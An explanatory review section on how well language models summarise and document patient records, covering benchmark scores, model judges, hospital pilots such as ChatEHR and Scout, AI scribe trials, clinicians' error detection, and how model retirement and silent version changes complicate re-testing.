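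If a model judge agrees with doctors as well as they agree with each other, it is about as reliable as one doctor, and that reliability may be high or low. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that model judges do well partly because they are more consistent than doctors, not because their judgement is better.

A model judge's consistency can also be a weakness, because averaging thousands of grades largely cancels out doctors' random errors but not a judge's steady preference for a certain style. In *InclusionMed*, OpenAI models graded both tests of medical reasoning, and OpenAI models received the two highest scores. One of those two models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged one of the tests. This doesn't prove bias, since OpenAI's models still received the highest ratings when Wu and colleagues tried judges from Anthropic and Google.

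### From reasoning scores to work in a patient's record

*InclusionMed* has the newest scores that allow a comparison between answering medical questions and working with records. Overall, Gemini 4 Argon came first of 22 models with 49.1 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 48.9). The reasoning score is the average of HealthBench Professional and a private test of difficult diagnoses. In PhysicianBench, the model works in a simulated record system, where it has to find information, carry out tasks such as entering orders, and document what it did. These are the results for the ten models that did best overall:

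| Model | Reasoning score | PhysicianBench cases completed | Documentation checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.7 | 46% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.3 | 40% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.4 | 61% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2 | 59% | 15.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.3 | 62% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.0 | 47% | 19.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 49.7 | 41% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.4 | 55% | 22.2% |
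| Kimi K3 | 43.9 | 33% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 42.7 | 53% | 14.1% |

Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the reasoning score and the number of completed cases is only 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. GPT-6 Astra has the highest reasoning score, but it completed 16 fewer cases out of 100 than Claude Fable 5.1.

The correlation is much stronger for documentation, which is closest to clinical writing, at 0.73. GPT-6 Astra was among the best at documenting its work and failed cases mainly for other reasons. For instance, it failed 19.6% of the checks on actions, compared with 10.7% for Fable 5.1. A model passes a case only if it passes every check, and cases have 6.7 checks on average, so even a fairly low failure rate per check leads to many failed cases.

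Even for documentation, the reasoning score is more useful for ruling out weak models than for choosing the best one. The five models with the highest scores failed between 10 and 15 of the 99 documentation checks, and differences that small could be chance. Kimi K3 failed 34. Qwen3.8 Max is an exception. It had the lowest reasoning score of the ten models, so a strict cut-off would have excluded it, but it documented its work about as well as the top models.

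The correlation of 0.12 is low partly because it covers only the top ten models. The researchers ranked the models by a total that includes both kinds of test, so a model that did poorly on one kind had to do well on the other to make the top ten. Across all 22 models, the correlation between the reasoning score and the average of the three tests that involve carrying out tasks is 0.65.

MedHELM's results for older models are similar. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest on clinical decisions (0.76) and tied for first on clinical notes (0.85), while Gemini 1.5 Pro came last overall and was also weak on notes. However, a jury of models graded most of the writing, so the note scores have the weaknesses described above.

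General ability helps less with omissions. Wu and colleagues tested 20 models and four medical search tools on the NOHARM cases. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. The judge often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, but omissions were also the most common error in the reviews of discharge summaries.

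### Whether the ranking holds in another hospital

Li and colleagues had the same models summarise cancer records from a Chinese hospital and from MIMIC. With an ordinary search step, the summaries received these average scores from 1 to 5:

| Model | Chinese hospital | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.74 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.67 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.67 | 4.02 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 2.42 | 3.90 |
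| Qwen3 8B | 1.49 | 2.48 |
| BioMistral 7B | 1.16 | 2.79 |

Of the four large models, Gemini came first on the Chinese records by a tiny margin and last on MIMIC, well behind GPT-4.1. Both small models did worse than all the large ones on both sets of records. A hospital could safely have used either set of results to reject the small models, but not to choose among the large ones.

The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so three of the four large models helped grade their own output. Li and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.7 between the judges' scores and the average score of three oncologists, measured on documents from eight models. If those models differed in quality as much as the ones in the table, a judge could correlate well with the oncologists just by telling good models from bad ones.

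Most benchmarks also come from a narrow range of places. In *InclusionMed*, 93% of the tasks were in English. The researchers could identify the country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

The software around a model also affects its results. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete advice helped general-purpose models but made the medical search tools worse. They also typed a small part of the benchmark into several products by hand, and wherever they could compare, the product did worse than the same system tested automatically through its programming interface. They ran the tests at different times, which may explain some of the difference, but hospital staff would use the product rather than the programming interface.

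### What a vendor's score is good for

Vendors have a reasonable case for using benchmarks. Gong and colleagues list the advantages of benchmarks as low cost, repeatability and direct comparison between models. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running nine models through all 35 MedHELM tests costs at most about $11,700, including the cost of using models as judges. Having clinicians check thousands of documents would cost far more, and they would have to repeat the work for every new model.

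Vendors can also point to evidence that better general models tend to do better at clinical work: the correlation of 0.65 across 22 models, and the gap between small and large models in both sets of cancer records. But the improvement is uneven. In the emergency department summaries, GPT-4 made far fewer inaccurate statements than GPT-3.5-turbo but left things out almost as often. A rising average can also hide bad individual answers. Top models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third below their average, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*.

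A hospital can therefore use public scores to narrow a long list of models to a few and to spot new releases worth testing. It should be more careful about rejecting a model that scores only slightly lower, as Qwen3.8 Max shows.

To choose among the remaining models, the hospital needs to test them on its own records, using the product and prompt its staff will use. Every model should summarise the same patients' records, so that none looks better because it had easier cases. Another language model can do some of the checking if the questions are narrow, such as whether the record supports a given sentence. Clinicians should first grade a sample themselves to see how often that model is wrong, and they still have to look for omissions. The test should include some of the hospital's longest records, because HealthBench and NOHARM use conversations or short case descriptions instead of full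 charts.

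## Observation of tools in use

When ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried an AI chart-review tool on recent patient records, they complained about missing information far more often than about invented facts. The tool, part of the hospital's Epic record software, summarised whichever notes the physician selected. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes the August and September 2024 test. The hospital had not yet released the tool, so the summaries did not guide anyone's care.

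The physicians, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively. They also commented on 147, and two reviewers sorted the comments by topic. These were the most relevant topics:

| Topic | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant summary | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, mainly too few tokens | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
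| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucinated or wrong information | 5 |

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, with a window of 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. That is a twelfth of the length of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin, and one physician complained that only two notes had fit. A newer model would remove this limit but might not prevent other omissions, since physicians often found that summaries left out facts from notes the model had received. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. The tool also used the same prompt for every department, although emergency and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart.

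Some physicians rated a summary positively and then described a fault in their comment. A hospital that collected only ratings would have missed those faults.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of a summary that changed the severity of a patient's narrowed aortic valve. According to the discussion section, the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but according to the physician's original comment, it changed the cardiologist's "severe" to "moderate". The comment is probably right, because the physician wrote it with the chart at hand. If so, the summary made the disease look milder than it was, which could delay treatment.

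### Whole records at Stanford

ChatEHR, which Stanford built for its own hospitals, works much closer to the scale that Gemini 1.5 Pro made possible. It loads a patient's whole record, or the part the user selects, and can then summarize it or answer questions about it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 trained users ran over 23,000 sessions in roughly the first three months after the launch in September 2025. The models processed 19 billion tokens in those sessions, or about 800,000 per session. By July 2026, the tool had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

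ChatEHR can switch between models, and the paper does not name the ones that wrote the summaries. If a record is too long for the model, the software splits it, sends the parts to the model separately and combines the answers. Splitting the record could itself cause errors. For example, if the split fell just after the first day of the invented hospital stay above, the model would read the first part with the old bisoprolol dose and no sign that it had changed.

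About 30% of requests were for summaries. Shah and colleagues estimated how many errors these contained with an automatic check:

1. The software cuts each summary into pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece, it finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether those passages support every fact in the piece.
4. Gemini sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

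| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The researchers reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the purpose of a patient's care. One example was describing tests for a lung problem as heart tests.

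The true error rate may be lower, because model judges flag some supported claims as unsupported. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for a similar check on Scout, a tool at Duke that searches and summarises patient records. They then reviewed by hand 187 claims from Scout's outputs about five patients. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 of these claims as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of them. The 170 claims it had accepted were all correct.

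If Stanford's judge raised false alarms as often as Duke's, Stanford's summaries would contain about 0.8 unsupported claims on average, compared with the reported 2.33 (2.33 × 6/17 ≈ 0.82). This estimate is only illustrative because the two hospitals used different judges and the Duke sample was small.

Like SummaC, the Stanford check can't detect omissions. The judge was also asked to identify the worst harm each summary could cause, but Shah and colleagues don't report the answers. They also don't give error rates by record length, although ChatEHR could provide rare evidence on real records of several hundred thousand tokens.

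User feedback is a poor substitute for these checks. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive, yet the judge found at least two unsupported claims in half of the summaries. Some of those findings were probably false alarms, but users may also have overlooked real errors or not bothered to report them. Feedback was also sparse at Duke, where users rated 277 of 6,641 interactions and 62.5% of the ratings were positive.

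Quality also varied with the task. In two earlier Stanford pilots, reviewers considered two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries for nurses.

An error count also leaves out the useful information a tool finds. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy in which almost 70 stains had failed to identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside the hospital, which led the pathologists to a definite answer.

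### Trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note. Several research groups have studied scribes in routine care, two of them in randomised trials. These studies show what happens when doctors use AI drafts every day, but they provide little evidence about long records because the input is a single conversation.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that began in November 2024. Researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of working.

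| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in note-writing time, compared with usual work | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | −17.2% to −1.8% | −9.4% to +5.9% |

Only Nabla produced a statistically significant time saving, and it was small. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the comparison group. Nabla might therefore have saved about 23 seconds per note. It may have saved more on the notes it drafted, since physicians used it in fewer than a third of visits.

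In a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, scribes reduced work exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Consultant360 reports that average quality scores for the notes ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, depending on the aspect rated.

Larger non-randomised studies have also found modest time savings. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other factors may have contributed. *Cognitive Workload and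 Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found 13 studies of scribes and rated the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

These researchers mostly measured time and well-being. To assess accuracy, the UCLA trial surveyed physicians, who reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 on a five-point scale for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla). The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The survey recorded only errors that physicians noticed and remembered.

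In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general examined 20 scribe products approved for the province's doctors, and all 20 produced inaccuracies, according to IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, 17 missed important mental-health details and nine hallucinated. These figures show how many products made each kind of error, but not how often they made it. Studies of individual drafts suggest that errors are common. In one, cited in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, 70% of drafts had at least one error.

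*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where Epic's scribe worked in Dutch. It turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient reports no fun". Those errors are easy to spot. After a cardiology patient talked about cancer treatment, another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. A hurried cardiologist could more easily miss that error, because it reads like normal medical advice and relates to something the patient had mentioned.

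### Summaries linked to their sources

A summary is easier to check if each statement points to the note it came from. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at a Boston hospital in which eight physicians tried such summaries for patients with heart failure. A language model extracted facts from earlier notes under fixed headings, then turned them into a summary, with the type and date of each source note listed at the end.

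Each physician answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using the record alone for some patients and the record plus a summary for others. The summaries made no clear difference to time or accuracy. Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their accuracy was 86.7% with a summary and 88.1% without. But seven of the eight physicians thought the summaries would save them time, which is a reason to measure time as well as ask about it.

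Physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. Those who used it for more of their answers finished faster and were no less accurate. Physicians valued the references for checking, but had to scroll to the end of the summary to use them. Some asked for references that appear when the cursor moves over a sentence.

Scout places its links beside each claim and shows the passage that the claim came from. In the Duke trial, 20 clinicians and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion. They did five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. Scout cut the average time from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. Senior physicians who did not know which method each person had used then scored the results from 0 to 10:

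| | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

Participants therefore worked faster without a measurable loss of quality, and their documents were more complete. This is the best evidence so far that a person and a tool together can do well, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had told participants to verify Scout's output, and a single physician designed and scored each type of task.

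Participants also felt they did slightly worse with Scout, although their scores don't show this. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about facts they have found themselves.

Neither study compared the same summaries with and without links, so neither shows whether the links helped anyone catch errors. But links do let a doctor check each statement against a short passage instead of searching the record for its basis.

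In the invented hospital stay, links to the source notes would expose the cardiology appointment, because no passage mentions it. But a link to the note of 3 March would seem to confirm the outdated bisoprolol dose. Gao and colleagues found this kind of error in Scout's output, where a claim rested on an old note that a newer one contradicted. Adding a link to the latest mention of the drug would help. Links would not reveal the missing lung nodule, because the summary has no sentence about it.

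### How many errors clinicians catch

The most direct measurement comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it properly (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

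These were short messages with only four errors, so the catch rate for discharge summaries could be quite different. The physicians may also have been less careful because they knew that no real patient would receive the replies.

Reviewers did much better with notes written by speech recognition. Human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology. But this higher catch rate may not apply to AI summaries, because a language model's errors usually read well, while a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

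Clinicians correct AI drafts in practice. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. Style edits were much rarer. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg, and others changed "due to" to "likely due to" where the cause was uncertain.

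The study by Guo and colleagues does not show what share of errors clinicians catch. It included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show how many drafts went into the record unchanged. The researchers also did not check whether the final notes were correct, so the number of errors that clinicians missed is unknown.

Trust can make people check less. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports what happened to the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong:

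| Radiologists' experience | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Rating an image differs from checking a document, and the review found no study that directly tested whether fluent generated text increases such misplaced trust. Shah and colleagues warn that users may verify less as they get used to AI-generated content, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how editing changed over time. No known study has followed the same clinicians for months to see whether they catch fewer errors in AI summaries.

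The effect of time pressure is also unclear. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In the Nabla group at UCLA, the average note took under four minutes in total, although most of those notes did not come from the scribe. The settings are too different for a firm comparison, but a clinician who spent that long editing every draft might save no time. A hospital that adopts a tool to save time therefore gives its staff a reason to check drafts less carefully.

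Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, because finding them means rereading the record. At 250 words a minute, rereading the median emergency chart in Wisconsin (58,662 words) would take almost four hours.

The simulation with patient messages doesn't confirm this difference. Physicians missed its four planted errors, which included both inaccuracies and omissions, at similar rates. This may be because the messages were short and even the false statements were easy to miss. No known experiment has compared the two kinds of error in summaries of long records.

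The San Diego physicians reported many omissions, but they had chosen the notes themselves and were assessing the tool. An emergency doctor who reads a summary because she has no time to read the chart is much less likely to notice an omission.

### Time saved and harm to patients

Hospitals tend to measure a tool's benefits more closely than its harms, and even the benefits can rest on assumptions. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat interface saves time worth about $2.2 million a year, assuming that 100 people make three queries a day and each query saves ten minutes. The Duke trial found that its tool saved 3.6 minutes per task. At that rate, Stanford's estimate would fall to about $0.8 million, though a query is not the same as a task. Neither figure accounts for errors, so a doctor who never checked the tool's output would appear to save the most time.

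Direct evidence on harm is scarce. The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event across about 15,250 visits in which physicians used a scribe. If staff had noticed and reported every such event, the true rate would probably be below one in 3,000 visits. But they could report only harm they had connected with a note. If a summary left out a lung nodule, the patient might not fall ill until long after a two-month trial had ended, and her next doctor might never learn that an earlier scan had shown it. UCLA Health says longer studies at several institutions are still needed to measure effects on the quality and costs of care.

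Without waiting for such studies, hospitals could have independent clinicians compare a random sample of signed notes and summaries, including those that nobody complained about, with the full record. This would show which errors the signing doctors miss. Shah and colleagues also recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. If users opened them less often over several months while the tool's error rate stayed the same, more errors would probably be reaching patients' records, even if user ratings improved.

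## Model versions, retirement and re-testing

A hospital can compare this month's error rate with last spring's only if it knows whether the same model wrote both sets of summaries. This is hard to know when the model runs on the provider's computers, because the provider decides how long each version stays available and can put a different model behind the same name. Google no longer serves Gemini 1.5 Pro, so outside researchers can't repeat the published tests of it.

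### One year per version

Google released two finished versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, after several previews, and served each for exactly one year. The table combines Google Cloud's lifecycle page, Google's list of changes to its Gemini API and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements:

| Model name | Released | Ended | Google's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
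| gemini-1.5-pro-001 | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | gemini-2.0-flash |
| gemini-1.5-pro-002 | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2025 | gemini-2.0-flash |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | gemini-3.5-flash or gemini-3.1-flash-lite |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | gemini-3.8-flash |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | gemini-3.6-flash |
| gemini-4-argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | gemini-4-carbon |

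The end dates in the last three rows apply to the Gemini API, Google's service for developers. Many companies instead use Google Cloud's platform (formerly Vertex AI), where the dates can differ.

Google Cloud recommended replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with gemini-2.0-flash, which belongs to a different product line. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Flash models are between the Pro models, which Google builds for deep reasoning, and the lighter Flash-Lite models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for three months when Google retired gemini-1.5-pro-002, but Google Cloud was still recommending gemini-2.0-flash in May 2026, weeks before that model's own shutdown. A developer who followed Google's advice each time would have changed models three times in just over a year, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Flash, 3.5 Flash and then 3.6 Flash.

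Even a model's retirement date can be uncertain. In April 2026, Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. It later changed the date on its lifecycle page to "not before" 16 October. On 18 September, Google restricted the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had already used them, and said it would serve them "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November and removed Gemini 2.5 Pro from the Gemini API four weeks later.

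Rules about where data is kept can also complicate replacing a model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app said its data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended successors seemed to run only in the US, the EU or on Google's global service. The developer had been told to expect a change in October. Google did not make Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada until 9 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A hospital with similar rules could have a tested successor and still not be allowed to use it.

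### The same name, a different model

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version without the user changing anything. On Google Cloud, an alias always points to the latest finished version in its series. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, the alias gemini-1.5-pro pointed to gemini-1.5-pro-002 in June 2025. It must have pointed to an earlier version before 002 came out in September 2024. A study that used the alias throughout that autumn could therefore have mixed two versions.

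Some users learned which version they had been using only when it stopped working. In the forum thread *New Project*, a developer reported that code requesting gemini-1.5-pro-latest had stopped working on 25 September 2025. The error message named gemini-1.5-pro-002, which did not appear in the code, and the developer at first suspected that Google was misdirecting the account's requests. The developer then tried gemini-2.5-pro-latest, which also failed, and gemini-2.5-flash, which worked. Trying names until one works is a poor way to choose a model for medical documents, but it is easy to do when a tool has stopped working and staff are waiting.

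When requests for a retired model return an error, users at least know that something has changed. More recently, Google has often redirected these requests to another model instead. Since 1 December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered Gemini API requests for gemini-2.5-pro. A study that ran from November into December could follow reporting guidelines by giving the exact model name and still contain output from two models.

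This also affects the tools that check summaries. Stanford's ChatEHR team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for unsupported claims. Anyone who repeated that check today through the Gemini API, under the same model name, would be using a different model. If the count of hallucinations per summary fell, the summaries might have improved, or the new model might just flag fewer claims.

Companies that resell access to models can redirect requests too. A customer of the hosting company Vercel suspected that a different model was answering requests for Gemini 3 Pro. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, the company confirmed that it had switched customers to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep their applications working. Most hospitals buy a finished product from a vendor, which puts at least one more company between them and the model than this customer had. They need a contract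 that requires the vendor to announce every model change in advance.

### Studies take longer than models last

Research on Gemini 1.5 Pro was still appearing in 2026. The ophthalmology questions date from spring 2024 and the plain-language radiology reports from November 2024, but both studies were published after Google had retired the model.

"Gemini 1.5 Pro" refers to at least three versions in these studies, and nobody can now measure how much they differed. The ophthalmology researchers give no version, but they probably used a preview, since the first finished release came out on 24 May 2024. *Needle Threading* used a preview from that month, and MedHELM used version 001. The radiology summaries could have come from 001 or 002, since both were available in November 2024.

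The gap between research and products has since widened. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes the pace up to early September, when Google had still not released the Pro model it had promised for June. Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis reported on the first, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Carbon and Hydrogen followed, then Neon became generally available on 18 November, after which Artificial Analysis wrote that Google was still accelerating. If Google keeps to its plan, Argon will be generally available on the Gemini API for only nine weeks in total. Recruiting clinicians and having them check a few hundred summaries could easily take longer.

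Older studies are still useful for what they show about methods. Overlap metrics, for example, have the same weakness whichever model wrote the text.

The kinds of error also remain a good guide to what a hospital should test. Outdated doses, invented follow-up appointments and omitted incidental findings arise partly from the records and the task, which change much more slowly than the models.

Studies of Gemini 1.5 Pro can't establish the error rate of a current model, or even a safe upper limit for it. Newer models are much stronger on average, but some kinds of error, such as omissions, may barely decline from one model to the next.

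### What can change besides the model

The text a clinician sees depends on several factors besides the model's weights (the numbers set during training). A vendor can change any of the other factors and still truthfully say it uses the same model.

**Safety filters** block content that the provider considers harmful. In the test of operation reports, a filter removed some frames from the surgical videos. A stricter filter could block a passage about self-harm or drug use, which may be the most important part of a psychiatric record.

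Many current models reason before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Google Cloud's comparison lists the default as "high" for Gemini 3.1 Pro and "medium" for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a developer who never chose a level would get a different one after switching between the two.

Longer reasoning can also cut a document short, because the output limit in Gemini 4 models covers both the reasoning and the final text. Google warns that Gemini 4 Carbon can reason for longer than Argon on complex tasks, and advises developers to check their output limits before their requests are redirected to Carbon. If a limit was just large enough for Argon, Carbon might reach it before finishing the document. A discharge summary could then lose its follow-up plan, which often comes last.

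Vendors add their own instructions to the user's request, and hospitals often can't see them. Some products also supply the first words of the model's answer, for instance to make it start with a certain heading. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not support this, so a vendor that relied on it has to rewrite its prompt when it switches to that model.

Google also retires embedding models, the separate models used to search notes by meaning. It shut down text-embedding-004 on the Gemini API in January 2026, though Google Cloud's lifecycle page lists it until April 2027. Different embedding models generally produce numbers that aren't comparable, so a hospital that switches models has to process all its notes again, and its search may then find different passages. When Google replaced a preview of gemini-embedding-2 in November 2026, it told users that they did not need to reprocess their text because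 the two versions represent meaning in the same way.

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same record can produce a different summary each time. The temperature setting (T) controls how random the choice is. If a token has probability pᵢ at T = 1, its probability at another temperature is pᵢ^(1/T) divided by the sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all possible tokens j.

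Suppose a model summarising the invented hospital stay above has reached the dose of bisoprolol. At T = 1, it gives the correct 2.5 mg a probability of 90% and the outdated 5 mg a probability of 10%. At T = 0.5, the odds go from 9:1 to 81:1, so the chance of the wrong dose falls to about 1.2%. A reviewer who reads one summary of this record will probably see the right dose at either temperature and learn little about how the error rates differ.

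Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make their results easier to repeat. Since Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, Google's models ignore custom temperatures. The request still goes through, so a researcher could report a temperature of zero without knowing it had no effect. Google suggests using the reasoning level and a fixed output format to make answers more predictable, but a dose can still vary between runs when the format is fixed.

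### The same test on two versions

The best-known study of changes between versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the tasks was a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam:

| Model | Correct in March | Correct in June | Questions with a different answer |
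|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 82.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.3% | 54.7% | 27.9% |

The newer GPT-4 did slightly worse. More surprisingly, GPT-3.5 scored about the same although it changed more than a quarter of its answers (last column). Some of these changes were from one wrong answer to another, but up to about 14% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong, with a similar number going the other way. An average can therefore stay the same while the errors affect different patients, and staff who have learned where a tool tends to fail would be looking for errors in the wrong places.

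The same study also shows that a small change in a model's behaviour can cause a large drop in its test score. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code itself had not become that much worse. A clinical product could fail in the same way if its software expects the heading "Medications" and a new model writes "Discharge medicines".

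In an early version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model that had switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would produce the same result. When the test also included non-prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, still a large drop. For the same reason, anyone re-testing a medical model needs records both with and without the finding being tested. If every record contains a lung nodule, the test can't show whether a new version mentions nodules when there are none.

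Answers can also change between attempts for no obvious reason. Krishna, Bhambra and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 150 radiology board-style questions three times over several weeks. GPT-4's accuracy stayed between about 77% and 81%, but it chose the same option all three times on only about 77% of the questions. The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT website, so random sampling and unannounced updates could both have contributed to the changes.

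Improvement between model versions can be uneven. In Google Cloud's own guide, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than 3.7 Flash on six of seven tests. The score on Terminal-bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, rose from 81.6% to 90.8%. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, fell from 45.7% to 45.4%, a difference too small to matter. None of the seven tests involves clinical writing, so a hospital can't tell from them whether its summaries will get better.

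The Pro and Flash labels are a poor guide to quality when the models come from different generations, so a move from Pro to Flash is not necessarily a step down. On the MRCR retrieval test with a million tokens, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about twice as high as the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

No known study has had clinicians review complete documents that successive Gemini versions wrote from the same long records. A hospital that wants to know how a version change affects its own documents will have to test this itself.

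### How many documents a re-test needs

Suppose 2% of the documents from the current version contain a serious error, and a hospital wants to know if the new version raises this to 4%. It plans to have clinicians review a separate random sample from each version. The number of documents it needs per version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.04 and p is their average, 0.03. The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real doubling four times out of five. The result is about 1,140 documents per version, or 2,280 in total. In a typical test of this size, reviewers would find about 23 serious errors from the old version and 46 from the new one.

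Reading 2,280 records once would take 266 hours at seven minutes per record, the median in the British primary care study. Checking the sentences would take more time, so few hospitals will do this for every new model.

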